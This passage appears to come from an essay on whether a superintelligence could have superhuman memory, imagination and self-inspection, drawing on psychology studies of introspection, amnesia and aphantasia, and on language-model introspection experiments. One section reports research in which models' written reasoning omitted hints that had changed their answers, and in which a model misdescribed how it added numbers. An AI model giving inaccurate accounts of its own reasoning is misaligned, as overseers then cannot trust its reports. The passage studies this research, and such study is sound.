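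Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion, in a lecture of 1951. He thought his theorems established that at least one of two things is true. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He had in mind questions about equations such as

*y*² = *x*³ − 2,

which the whole numbers *x* = 3 and *y* = 5 satisfy. If an equation has a solution in whole numbers, someone who tries all the possibilities in order will eventually find it. So for an equation to be absolutely unsolvable in Gödel's sense, it would have to have no solution, and nobody could ever prove that it has none.

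Gödel favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. Under the second alternative, a machine superintelligence would also be limited, because any consistent machine has a *G* of its own. Its designers could add that statement as an axiom to get a machine that proves everything the first one could and more, but the new machine would have its own *G*. They could repeat this indefinitely without reaching a machine that has none.

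## Self-inspection

Jacques Hadamard could describe the images he saw while thinking through a proof, but he could not always say where his ideas came from. Once, when a noise woke him abruptly, he immediately saw the solution to a problem he had long been working on, using an approach he had never tried. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) quotes his story alongside similar ones from other mathematicians and writers. All of them became aware of a result without being aware of the work that had produced it.

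A superintelligence that ran on a computer might inspect itself better than people can, because it could have a complete copy of its own program. It might then be able to see exactly how it thinks and repair whatever works badly. Doing this would take several abilities, and people have some of them to a much greater extent than others.

### Four meanings of self-inspection

A hospital patient with a fever shows how these abilities differ. The hourly temperature chart at the end of the bed is a *record* that anyone can read. A doctor who knows that an infection is causing the fever has *understanding*, which the chart alone doesn't provide. When the fever leads the patient to say "I feel feverish" without having seen the chart, the patient is making a *direct report*. Someone who gives the patient a drug that lowers the temperature makes a *change*.

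People have a little of each ability with their own minds. Their records are poor, because memory keeps only fragments and even a good brain scan averages the activity of huge numbers of nerve cells. Much of their understanding of how minds work comes from studying other people. They make direct reports all the time, such as when they say they are hungry or have a headache. They can also change how their minds work, but only indirectly, through practice, sleep, drugs or therapy. Faloon increased his digit span elevenfold without needing to know anything about the nerve cells involved.

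### What people know about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can directly report the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

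In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, students gave the expected word 20 per cent of the time if they had seen the cue and 10 per cent if they had not. Nearly all of them remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

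Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

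According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in these situations rely on beliefs about what usually causes what, rather than observing the causes of their behaviour. They learn many of these beliefs from their culture. Nisbett and N. Bellows tested this by asking participants to read a file about a woman and judge her in four ways. Details in the file, such as whether she was physically attractive, varied between participants, so the researchers could measure how much each detail affected the judgements. Participants then estimated these effects themselves. A group of observers, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect a person.

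The researchers compared the estimates with the real effects using a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For judgements of the woman's intelligence, the participants scored 0.94 and the observers 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the participants scored −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows no special self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers now apply much the same standard to machines.

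The studies have several weaknesses. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants could have been responding to what the situation seemed to demand. Other psychologists reanalysed the data about the woman's file and found evidence that the participants had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

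People can also describe some of their mental methods correctly. Faloon's account of how he grouped digits, for example, fitted his response times. He had adopted the method deliberately and knew its steps, but he would have found it much harder to say how he recognised 3492 as a time for the mile. Nisbett and Wilson similarly distinguished the intermediate results of thinking, which people can often report, from the process that leads from one result to the next.

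### Explaining a choice one did not make

In the stocking study, the researchers knew that position had influenced the group, but could not show that any particular shopper was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got around this with a card trick. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

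People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if every later sign of detection is counted, including what people said in interviews. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked quite different. They noticed more often with unlimited time to choose, but still missed most of the swaps.

Participants also explained choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the photograph they were now holding. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews showed people had not just been afraid to say that something was odd.

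The experiment shows that people can confidently explain, in detail, a choice they never made, so confidence and detail are poor evidence that someone is reporting a real cause. It does not show that people had no reasons for their original choices. Choosing between strangers' faces also matters little to most people, and they may keep better track of more important decisions.

### What people know about their present experience

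Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) disputes part of this, arguing that people make large mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect on it calmly.

Schwitzgebel's best example is vision. Human eyes detect fine detail only in the central one or two degrees of view, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, but most people think they see a fairly wide area clearly at any moment, such as a good part of the desk in front of them. Anyone can test this by taking a playing card from a deck without looking at it, staring straight ahead and slowly moving the card in from the side. The card has to be almost in the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen. He thinks people overestimate how much they see clearly because they check whether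 something looks clear by looking straight at it, which makes it clear.

The card shows what people can detect, which may differ from what they experience. The brain might use general knowledge to fill in detail, so that people do experience the whole desk sharply. They would then be right about their experience and wrong only about their eyesight. Schwitzgebel considers this possibility but doubts that the experience is nearly as sharp as people say.

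He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks inward and finds no anger, but she is usually right, because she can judge his feelings from his face better than he can by introspection. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this is a failure of self-knowledge, since an outsider does better.

Philosophers who defend introspection usually do so for a narrower range of cases. Schwitzgebel agrees that someone who looks at a bright red object in good light and judges that they are having an experience of red could hardly be mistaken, but he replies that they could hardly be mistaken about the object either, so introspection is no more secure than ordinary sight. Brie Gertler and others have made the stronger argument that when a person attends to a pain and thinks "I am feeling *this*", the pain itself is part of the thought, which leaves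 very little room for error.

Schwitzgebel considers infallible judgements trivial because they make themselves true. For example, "I am thinking about elephants" is true whenever anyone thinks it. This explanation is less convincing for pain, since believing one has a headache doesn't cause a headache. It seems reasonable to trust people about simple things they are feeling or attending to now, less about complicated experiences, and much less about causes.

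It is also unclear what more introspection would involve. In *Introspection, What?*, Schwitzgebel compares introspection to taking in a poster at a conference. A visitor has no special faculty for this, and may look at the poster, listen to its author, or do both. Similarly, he thinks people judge their own mental states by whatever mixture of processes helps. If he is right, there is no single human faculty to enlarge, and a superintelligence would need many separate improvements to become a perfect introspector.

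### Reading one's own code

Some writers expect machines to avoid these problems. In the online chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Luke Muehlhauser lists several ways a machine could surpass people. For example, he writes that people have almost no access to the procedures they think with and cannot easily edit them, while machines can already inspect and edit theirs. He mentions Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It used rules of thumb, including some for changing the others.

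Yudkowsky (2002) makes a similar comparison in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. People perceive only the highest levels of their own minds. They can remember a birthday party, but "you cannot remember your hippocampus encoding the memory". He expected artificial minds to have fundamental advantages over evolved ones, particularly in improving themselves. He was also impressed by Eurisko, though he noted that its results were controversial and that Lenat may have exaggerated them somewhat.

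Eurisko's rules were in a form that a programmer could read. The parameters of a language model are just numbers, and having them all is very different from understanding them. A person who read one parameter a second for 16 hours a day would need

8,000,000,000 ÷ (57,600 × 365) ≈ 380 years

to finish a model with 8 billion of them, and would have learned almost nothing about why the model behaves as it does. Kantamneni and Tegmark had every parameter of their small models before they began. Their achievement was to work out that the models were adding numbers by rotation.

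A person with a complete brain scan would be in the same position. If the scan listed the strength of every connection between their nerve cells, they would have trillions of numbers and still not know why they prefer tea to coffee. There is some evidence for this from a roundworm with only 302 nerve cells. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its connections in 1986, but they still cannot predict its behaviour in detail from the map. Yudkowsky makes the general point himself when he says that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms does not tell anyone how to build one.

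Language models do not ordinarily read their parameters. A model computes with its parameters, much as a person thinks with nerve cells, but no information about them appears in its context window unless someone puts it there. A context window of a million pieces of text could hold at most one eight-thousandth of 8 billion parameters at a time.

Still, a machine's record is much better than any brain scan people are likely to have soon, because it is exact, complete and executable. A researcher can copy the model, change one number, give both versions the same question and compare the answers, then repeat this millions of times. Neuroscientists cannot do anything like this with a person. A capable AI system could run such experiments on copies of itself and would probably come to understand its own workings far better than people understand theirs.

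But anyone with the same files could do the same experiments. A rival system with a stolen copy would know as much about the first system as that system knew about itself. The record provides an unusually good opportunity for science, but not the privileged self-knowledge people have when they report a headache that no one else can see.

### How language models explain themselves

Language models describe their own thinking fluently but sometimes wrongly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the total, while the other worked out that the last digit was 5. If the estimate was, say, 92, the nearest number ending in 5 was 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1.

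This closely resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. The model's explanation was a plausible account of how someone might add two numbers. It came from human writing about arithmetic, and any outsider could have given it.

In the same year, other Anthropic researchers ran an experiment similar to Maier's on models that write out their reasoning. They gave the models questions with hints at the answers. The models often changed their answers to match the hint, but their written reasoning mentioned it in well under half of those cases. A model's written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of what it did.

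A model can describe itself accurately without inspecting itself. It may correctly call itself a transformer, for example, only because its developers trained it to say so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore adds three requirements to accuracy. First, the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Second, this dependence must be internal, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output. Third, the model must in some way represent that it is in the state before it says so. Lindsey could test this third requirement only indirectly.

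Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan (2025) proposed a lower standard, by which a model introspects whenever it describes an internal state accurately and the state causes the description. Their example was *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model that has written a rather wild sentence can infer from it that its temperature is high. Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues objected that anyone else could read the sentence and reach the same conclusion. They would count a report as introspective only if the model reached it by a more reliable method than any available to an outsider with the same amount of computing.

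Both definitions describe something people do, since people often learn about themselves by noticing their own behaviour. But the stricter one, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's standard, is more useful for deciding whether self-inspection gives a machine an advantage.

Tests of whether models have inside knowledge of themselves have given mixed results. In 2025 Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked open models questions about grammar and compared the answers with the probabilities the same models gave to the sentences. If the models had inside knowledge, their answers should have matched their own probabilities better than a similar model's, but they did not. Felix Binder and colleagues, however, found that a model could learn to predict its own behaviour in simple imaginary situations more accurately than a second model could, even after the second had trained on examples of the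 first one's behaviour. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey's own experiments are the most direct test so far, because he controlled the state that the model had to report. He first recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to respond to a request such as "Tell me about bread". By subtracting its average activity for other words, he obtained a pattern that represented bread. If *h* is the model's normal activity at one stage of its processing, *v* is the pattern and *α* is a number that sets its strength, the altered activity is

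*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

He told the model he might inject a thought in this way, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say it noticed something before mentioning the word, and then name the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model he tested, did this about 20 per cent of the time when he planted the pattern at the best stage and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything.

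In one odd failure, after Lindsey planted the pattern for "ocean", the model denied that there was an injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". If the pattern was too strong, it took over the whole response. Planting patterns did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain its reports of injected thoughts. But the model rarely recognised the planted concept unless told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

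Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The models often detected that something was unusual but couldn't identify it. When Alibaba's model Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three times out of four. The wrong answers were common words for pleasant, concrete things, with no apparent connection to the concepts the researchers had planted.

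Lederman and Mahowald think noticing and naming are separate. The planted pattern makes the model more likely to produce the right word whether or not it has recognised anything, so naming the word may involve no self-inspection. When they removed the pattern just before the answer began, correct naming fell sharply. In another version of the experiment, making the word appear earlier in the conversation improved naming much more than noticing.

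Lederman and Mahowald also found that some of Qwen's apparent noticing was false. When they planted a strong pattern at the stage of processing where Qwen seemed most introspective, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16 per cent of its coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported planted thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so they still think that some of the noticing was real. At many other stages, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received a planted thought, which suggests that it tended to say yes to such questions.

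In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind this, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3. They found one group of components that responds to planted patterns and another that makes the model answer "no" by default. When the first group is active enough, it suppresses the second. Naming the concept depends mostly on other components later in the model's processing, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

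The ability to notice planted thoughts comes from training that follows learning to predict text. Before that later training, Gemma claimed to notice a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been planted. In another model whose stages of training were public, the ability appeared only when developers trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Macar and colleagues found that the later training also suppresses the ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and apparently also learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing, it noticed far more of the planted patterns, but it also raised some false alarms.

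| Model | Noticed a planted concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | 20% or more | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same Gemma with refusal removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

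The researchers used different settings, so the table does not rank the models. It does show that a few models can tell that something has disturbed their processing but usually can't tell more than that, like a person who feels unwell without knowing why. The last two rows also suggest that the ability comes in degrees and that developers could increase it. Macar and colleagues increased it again by training a small addition to the model, which then noticed new concepts 75 percentage points more often, with no increase in false alarms.

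All of these models are now well behind the best ones, which may do better. Planting a pattern is also an artificial way to create a mental state, so the results may not carry over to states that arise when a model works normally.

### What no mind can always predict about itself

Even a perfect self-inspector would face some limits. It may seem that one of them is having a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. But this is not a real obstacle. Consider the instruction

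Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will print exactly the same line. The words appear once as an instruction and once as the text it works on, which stops the regress. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem which implies that any program can be written to obtain its own complete text and use it however the programmer likes.

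Prediction is a different matter. Suppose someone claims to have a perfect predictor, *P*. Given the text of any program that answers yes or no, *P* says in advance which answer the program will give. A programmer can then write a contrary program, *D*, that works as follows:

1. *D* obtains its own text.
2. *D* runs *P* on that text to find out what *D* will answer.
3. *D* gives the opposite answer.

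*D* answers the opposite of whatever *P* predicts, yes or no. If *P* never reaches a prediction, *D* waits forever, so *P* still fails. So no program can correctly predict every program, and *D* in particular cannot use *P* to predict itself. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

This result has limited scope. A program that always answers yes can predict itself perfectly, and even *D* can only defeat a prediction that it takes into account. An outsider can predict *D* by running a copy of it and not telling *D* the result. The same applies to people. Someone determined to do the opposite of whatever they predict will never predict themselves correctly, however clever they are, but a friend who knows about this habit might predict them easily.

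Time sets another limit, which applies even to a mind with no wish to be contrary. Suppose that a program's whole run takes *T* steps, and that part of the run consists of simulating all of it, one step at a time, to find out how it ends. The simulation takes at least *T* steps, and the program needs at least one more to use the result, so

*T* ≥ *T* + 1,

which is impossible. A program can get around this only by predicting part of what it will do, or by finding a shortcut. Shortcuts are common in practice. People often know what they will order in a restaurant without imagining the whole evening, and a superintelligence could presumably predict a great deal of its own behaviour in a similar way.

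Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also implies that a mind that reasoned entirely within one consistent formal system, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, could never prove by its own rules that those rules are free of contradiction.

All of these limits would apply to an enhanced human mind as well as to a computer, because they arise for any reasoner that tries to describe or predict itself.

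### More of a human ability, or a new one

Understanding is the clearest example of a human ability that a superintelligence would have more of. People already study minds by observing, forming theories and testing them. An AI system that worked out what its own parameters do would be using the same method, but faster, with better data and on a subject it could copy. It could understand itself far better than people understand themselves without having a different kind of understanding.

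Direct report is probably also a matter of degree, at least for simple states. People vary in how well they recognise their own moods, and the experiments on Gemma suggest that training can improve a model's reports. Reports about causes are harder. People often cannot report why they made a choice, because the process behind it left no trace they can describe. Even with more attention, the shoppers would not have noticed that position had influenced them. To report the causes of its choices reliably, a mind would need connections from its processes to its reports that humans do not seem to have, and adding them would change how the mind is organised.

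No human has ever had a complete record of their own mind, but having one would not by itself make a mind less human. A person with a perfect brain scan in a filing cabinet would think just as before. Under the usual distinction between enhancements and tools, the scan would be a tool until the person's mind could use it directly.

The ability to make exact changes to one's own mind has the weakest human counterpart. In some respects, machines resemble people here. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums, and their activity moved towards the pattern for that subject. When he told them not to think about the subject, the activity still rose above its normal level, though by less. People have the same trouble when told not to think about a white bear. Controlling a passing thought in this way does not alter the mind itself.

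Editing parameters is a much more powerful kind of change, and it does not always require understanding. Developers change billions of parameters during training without knowing what most of them do. A superintelligence could make a thousand copies of itself, alter each one slightly, test them all and keep the best. It could also restore an earlier version if a change turned out to be a mistake. A person who tries meditation or a new drug has only one brain to test it on and cannot restore it from a saved copy.

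## Whether the capacities can exist apart from a human mind

Jacques Hadamard drew on all three capacities when he described how he thought about Euclid's proof. He remembered the argument, pictured its parts as a mass and some points, and inspected the picture well enough to describe it to other people. In a healthy person, these capacities work together so smoothly that they can seem like one. If each can exist without the others, or without human motives, feelings and experience, a superintelligence could have superhuman versions of all three but otherwise have little in common with a human mind.

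### Losing one capacity and keeping another

The oldest evidence comes from people with brain damage. A *dissociation* is a case in which someone lacks one mental capacity while another is intact. A single dissociation can mislead, because the intact capacity may be less demanding. Psychologists are more convinced by a *double dissociation*, in which a second person has the opposite pattern.

Working memory and long-term memory, for example, can be impaired separately. In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards H.M. could form hardly any lasting memories of events, but he could still repeat a string of digits of normal length. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described another man, K.F., who could repeat only one or two digits but had a normal long-term memory.

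Parts of long-term memory can also fail separately. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes how a viral infection effectively destroyed Clive Wearing's hippocampus. He can no longer relive past events but has kept most of his knowledge of facts. Reasoning can also survive such damage. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients with damage to both hippocampi how events might have turned out differently. The patients found plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people did, although they tended to avoid any that required picturing a space.

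Most such patients had years of ordinary memory before their injuries and may still rely on skills they built with it. Damage in early childhood is a better test. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged early in life. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, but they had attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and acquired a fairly normal stock of facts. People can therefore gain general knowledge, as well as keep it, with very little memory for events.

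### Remembering the past and imagining a scene

Memory and imagination are harder to separate. When H.M. was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*. *Eliminating episodic memory?* describes K.C., who after a traffic accident could neither recall any event from his life nor imagine a future one. *Constructing, Perceiving, and Maintaining Scenes* reports that D.B. could not picture his own past or future but could reason about past and future events in general.

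Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested the connection directly. They asked five patients with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi, and ten similar healthy people, to imagine ten scenes. Seven had everyday settings, such as a beach or a pub, and three were possible events in the participant's own future, such as one at Christmas. The researchers told participants to invent something new rather than describe a memory. They scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60, combining the number of details with ratings by the participant and a scorer.

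The patients averaged 27.5, compared with 45.1 for the healthy group. They mentioned fewer objects, sensations and actions, and fewer than half as many spatial relations. They often described what they imagined as a collection of separate images instead of a whole scene. Even so, they felt almost as present in their imagined scenes as the healthy participants.

Hassabis and colleagues considered several other explanations. The patients had a reminder of the task in front of them and did not repeat themselves, which suggests they had not forgotten it. One patient did no better when given relevant pictures, sounds and smells, so the problem was probably not a lack of ideas for what belongs in a pub or a market. The healthy participants rated their scenes as not very similar to any real memories, which suggests they were not borrowing from them. The researchers concluded that the hippocampus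 supplies a spatial setting that holds the details of a scene together, and that people need this setting both to remember an event and to imagine one. A rival theory is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, which amnesia makes unavailable.

Both theories have exceptions. One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes normally. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports the same result for Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, but the remaining tissue was still active and may have been enough for them to imagine scenes. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes a similar case, though another team had found the same patient impaired. Larry Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that their patients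 with hippocampal damage could imagine the future normally, but critics called this result anomalous.

Even if the connection between memory and imagination holds for most people, it shows only that one part of the human brain supports both. A petrol car's engine also heats the cabin, so the cabin goes cold when the engine breaks, but an electric heater can warm a cabin without an engine. Similarly, a designer might be able to build a machine that constructs scenes without keeping any record of its past. In people, though, memory and imagination share so much machinery that we shouldn't assume giving a person extra memory would leave their imagination unchanged.

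### Mathematics without mental pictures

The scenes in these experiments are also very different from a tesseract or the zeta function. People with *aphantasia*, who have little or no voluntary mental imagery, provide a better test of mathematical imagination. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* estimates that they make up 2 to 5 per cent of the population, while *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* gives 0.7 per cent for the extreme form.

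Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, compared 14 people with aphantasia and 16 people with ordinary imagery. To check that the groups' imagery really differed, they showed a different picture to each eye, so that the person usually saw only one at a time. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand makes most people more likely to see it. People with ordinary imagery saw the picture they had imagined in 61 per cent of trials, but those with aphantasia did so in only 53 per cent, which was not reliably different from chance.

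The people with aphantasia, when describing events from their lives, gave far fewer details about what they had seen and felt and about when and where it happened, but just as many general facts. They were no slower than the others at sums such as 31 + 82, averaging 3.87 seconds against 3.90.

Adding two numbers takes little imagination, but people with aphantasia seem to manage harder mathematics as well. Among people who contacted researchers about their imagery, those with aphantasia were more likely than the others to work in science or mathematics, though people who choose to get in touch may not be typical. Still, Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that scientists often had weak visual imagery.

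People with aphantasia seem to keep a sense of space. In *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, Liu and Bartolomeo asked questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia answered as accurately as others but more slowly, except on questions about spatial layouts. Blind mathematicians have a sense of space too. So there is good evidence that people can do mathematics without mental pictures, but no evidence that they can do it without a sense of space.

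### Savant skills

Savants have an exceptional skill, such as calculation or music, and often have serious difficulties in other areas. *Iconic Mathematics* describes Kim Peek, the inspiration for the film *Rain Man*, who could tell people within seconds which weekday they were born on. He reportedly remembered the contents of more than 9,000 books, reading each page in about nine seconds.

The weekday skill is less mysterious than it looks. An ordinary year moves a date on by one weekday, and a leap year moves it by two. Any 28 years normally include seven leap years, so the date moves

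28 + 7 = 35

weekdays, which is exactly five weeks, and the calendar repeats. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* suggests that savants learn such regularities through an obsessive interest in calendars. The mathematicians Alexander Aitken and John Conway had the same skill without a savant's difficulties.

*Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* is more sceptical, and argues that scientists often call someone a savant without good evidence. Its example is Daniel Tammet, who could recite the decimals of 13 ÷ 97. These repeat every 96 digits, so a person can memorise them in chunks. Ronald Doerfler timed Tammet's recitation and found that he slowed down where one chunk would end and the next begin, as one would expect if he used an ordinary memory technique.

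Savants show that an outstanding skill does not require outstanding general ability, but not that the skill can exist by itself. A savant who can work out the weekday of a given date still perceives, remembers, understands questions and cares about calendars. It is also hard to tell which features of an unusual mind produced the skill, as with S., whose memory came with intrusive images.

### Why human abilities rise together

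Savants are rare, and most people who do well on one kind of mental test also do fairly well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and explained it by a *general factor*, *g*, which contributes to every score. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is whatever is specific to that test and *λ*ᵢ measures how much the test depends on *g*. If everything is on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is *λ*ᵢ × *λ*ⱼ. A vocabulary test with a *λ* of 0.8 and a spatial puzzle with one of 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.48, although they seem to have little in common.

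Nobody has settled what *g* is. It could be a single property of the brain, or different tests could draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Abilities could also strengthen each other during childhood. Whatever the cause, *g* describes how people differ from each other, not which parts of a mind depend on each other. People with long arms usually have long legs, but someone who loses an arm can still walk. *g* is therefore compatible with all the dissociations.

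The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a stronger reason to think that general reasoning cannot be a detachable part. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception depends on *modules*, systems that handle one kind of input and make little use of what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing different ways look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

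Fodor thought that deciding what to believe works quite differently. Anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant, so a detective may need to know about tides, dogs or divorce law to work out who left a gate open. People also prefer explanations that are simple and require few changes to their other beliefs, and they can judge this only by considering those beliefs together. A module cut off from the rest of the mind could not draw on everything the person knows or judge how well an explanation fits with their other beliefs.

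Critics such as Peter Carruthers replied that Fodor modelled everyday thinking on science, in which many people compare evidence for years. Someone deciding where to have lunch considers very little, and a collection of modules with good shortcuts might be able to make that decision. This is a fair point about everyday thinking, but a superintelligence would have to do science, where Fodor's argument is strongest.

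The argument supports the claim that general reasoning needs access to a great deal of knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that the knowledge must belong to a human being or include memories of a life. People with amnesia can reason well because they keep their factual knowledge, as Fodor's account would suggest. Fodor also doubted that ordinary computation could apply the right knowledge to a problem. That doubt is hard to maintain now that language models find useful combinations of tools from distant branches of mathematics, although they may not take all their knowledge into account in the way he described.

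### An uneven profile

AI systems provide a different kind of dissociation, one that does not result from damage. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested for *artificial general intelligence*, which they define as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their tests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of test results. The theory places *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026).

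Hendrycks and colleagues left out bodily abilities such as touch and movement, and tested ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored as follows.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
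| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. No healthy adult has a profile like this, though Clive Wearing's is closer. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers work around the lack of memory by putting huge amounts of text in the context window, and reduce false statements by letting the model search for facts. The researchers consider these workarounds a poor substitute for a memory that learns from experience, because they become expensive and unreliable when a task lasts for weeks.

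GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, but it is now well behind the best models, so that score is not a permanent limit. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores in November 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention research showing that many abilities of AI models improve together as developers use more computing power to train them. This looks rather like a general factor, but the common cause, computing power, is outside the model, and a model's abilities can still be very uneven.

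### Using a human map for another kind of mind

A list of human abilities may be the wrong way to describe a machine. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory, although its context window holds far more text than anyone could keep in mind. Only two of the ten points were for text, and GPT-4 had already earned both. The other eight were for sounds, images and combinations of the two. Full marks represent a highly proficient adult, so a model cannot earn extra points for exceeding that level.

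A test that measures an ability in people may not measure the same ability in a machine. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which researchers use as measuring instruments, from abilities, which they infer from the results. Repeating digits is a reasonable measure of working memory in people because people who do well at it also do well at related tasks. A tape recorder can repeat digits perfectly, but this is no evidence that it can do mental arithmetic.

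*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out an advantage of using an existing list of abilities. Psychologists chose the abilities before anyone tested a machine, so a developer cannot pass by picking subjects that suit its system. But a system could cover all ten abilities and still fail to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the definition does not specify whether a system that performs only when prompted should count.

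Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not mention human abilities at all. They imagined testing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and defined its intelligence as

Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*),

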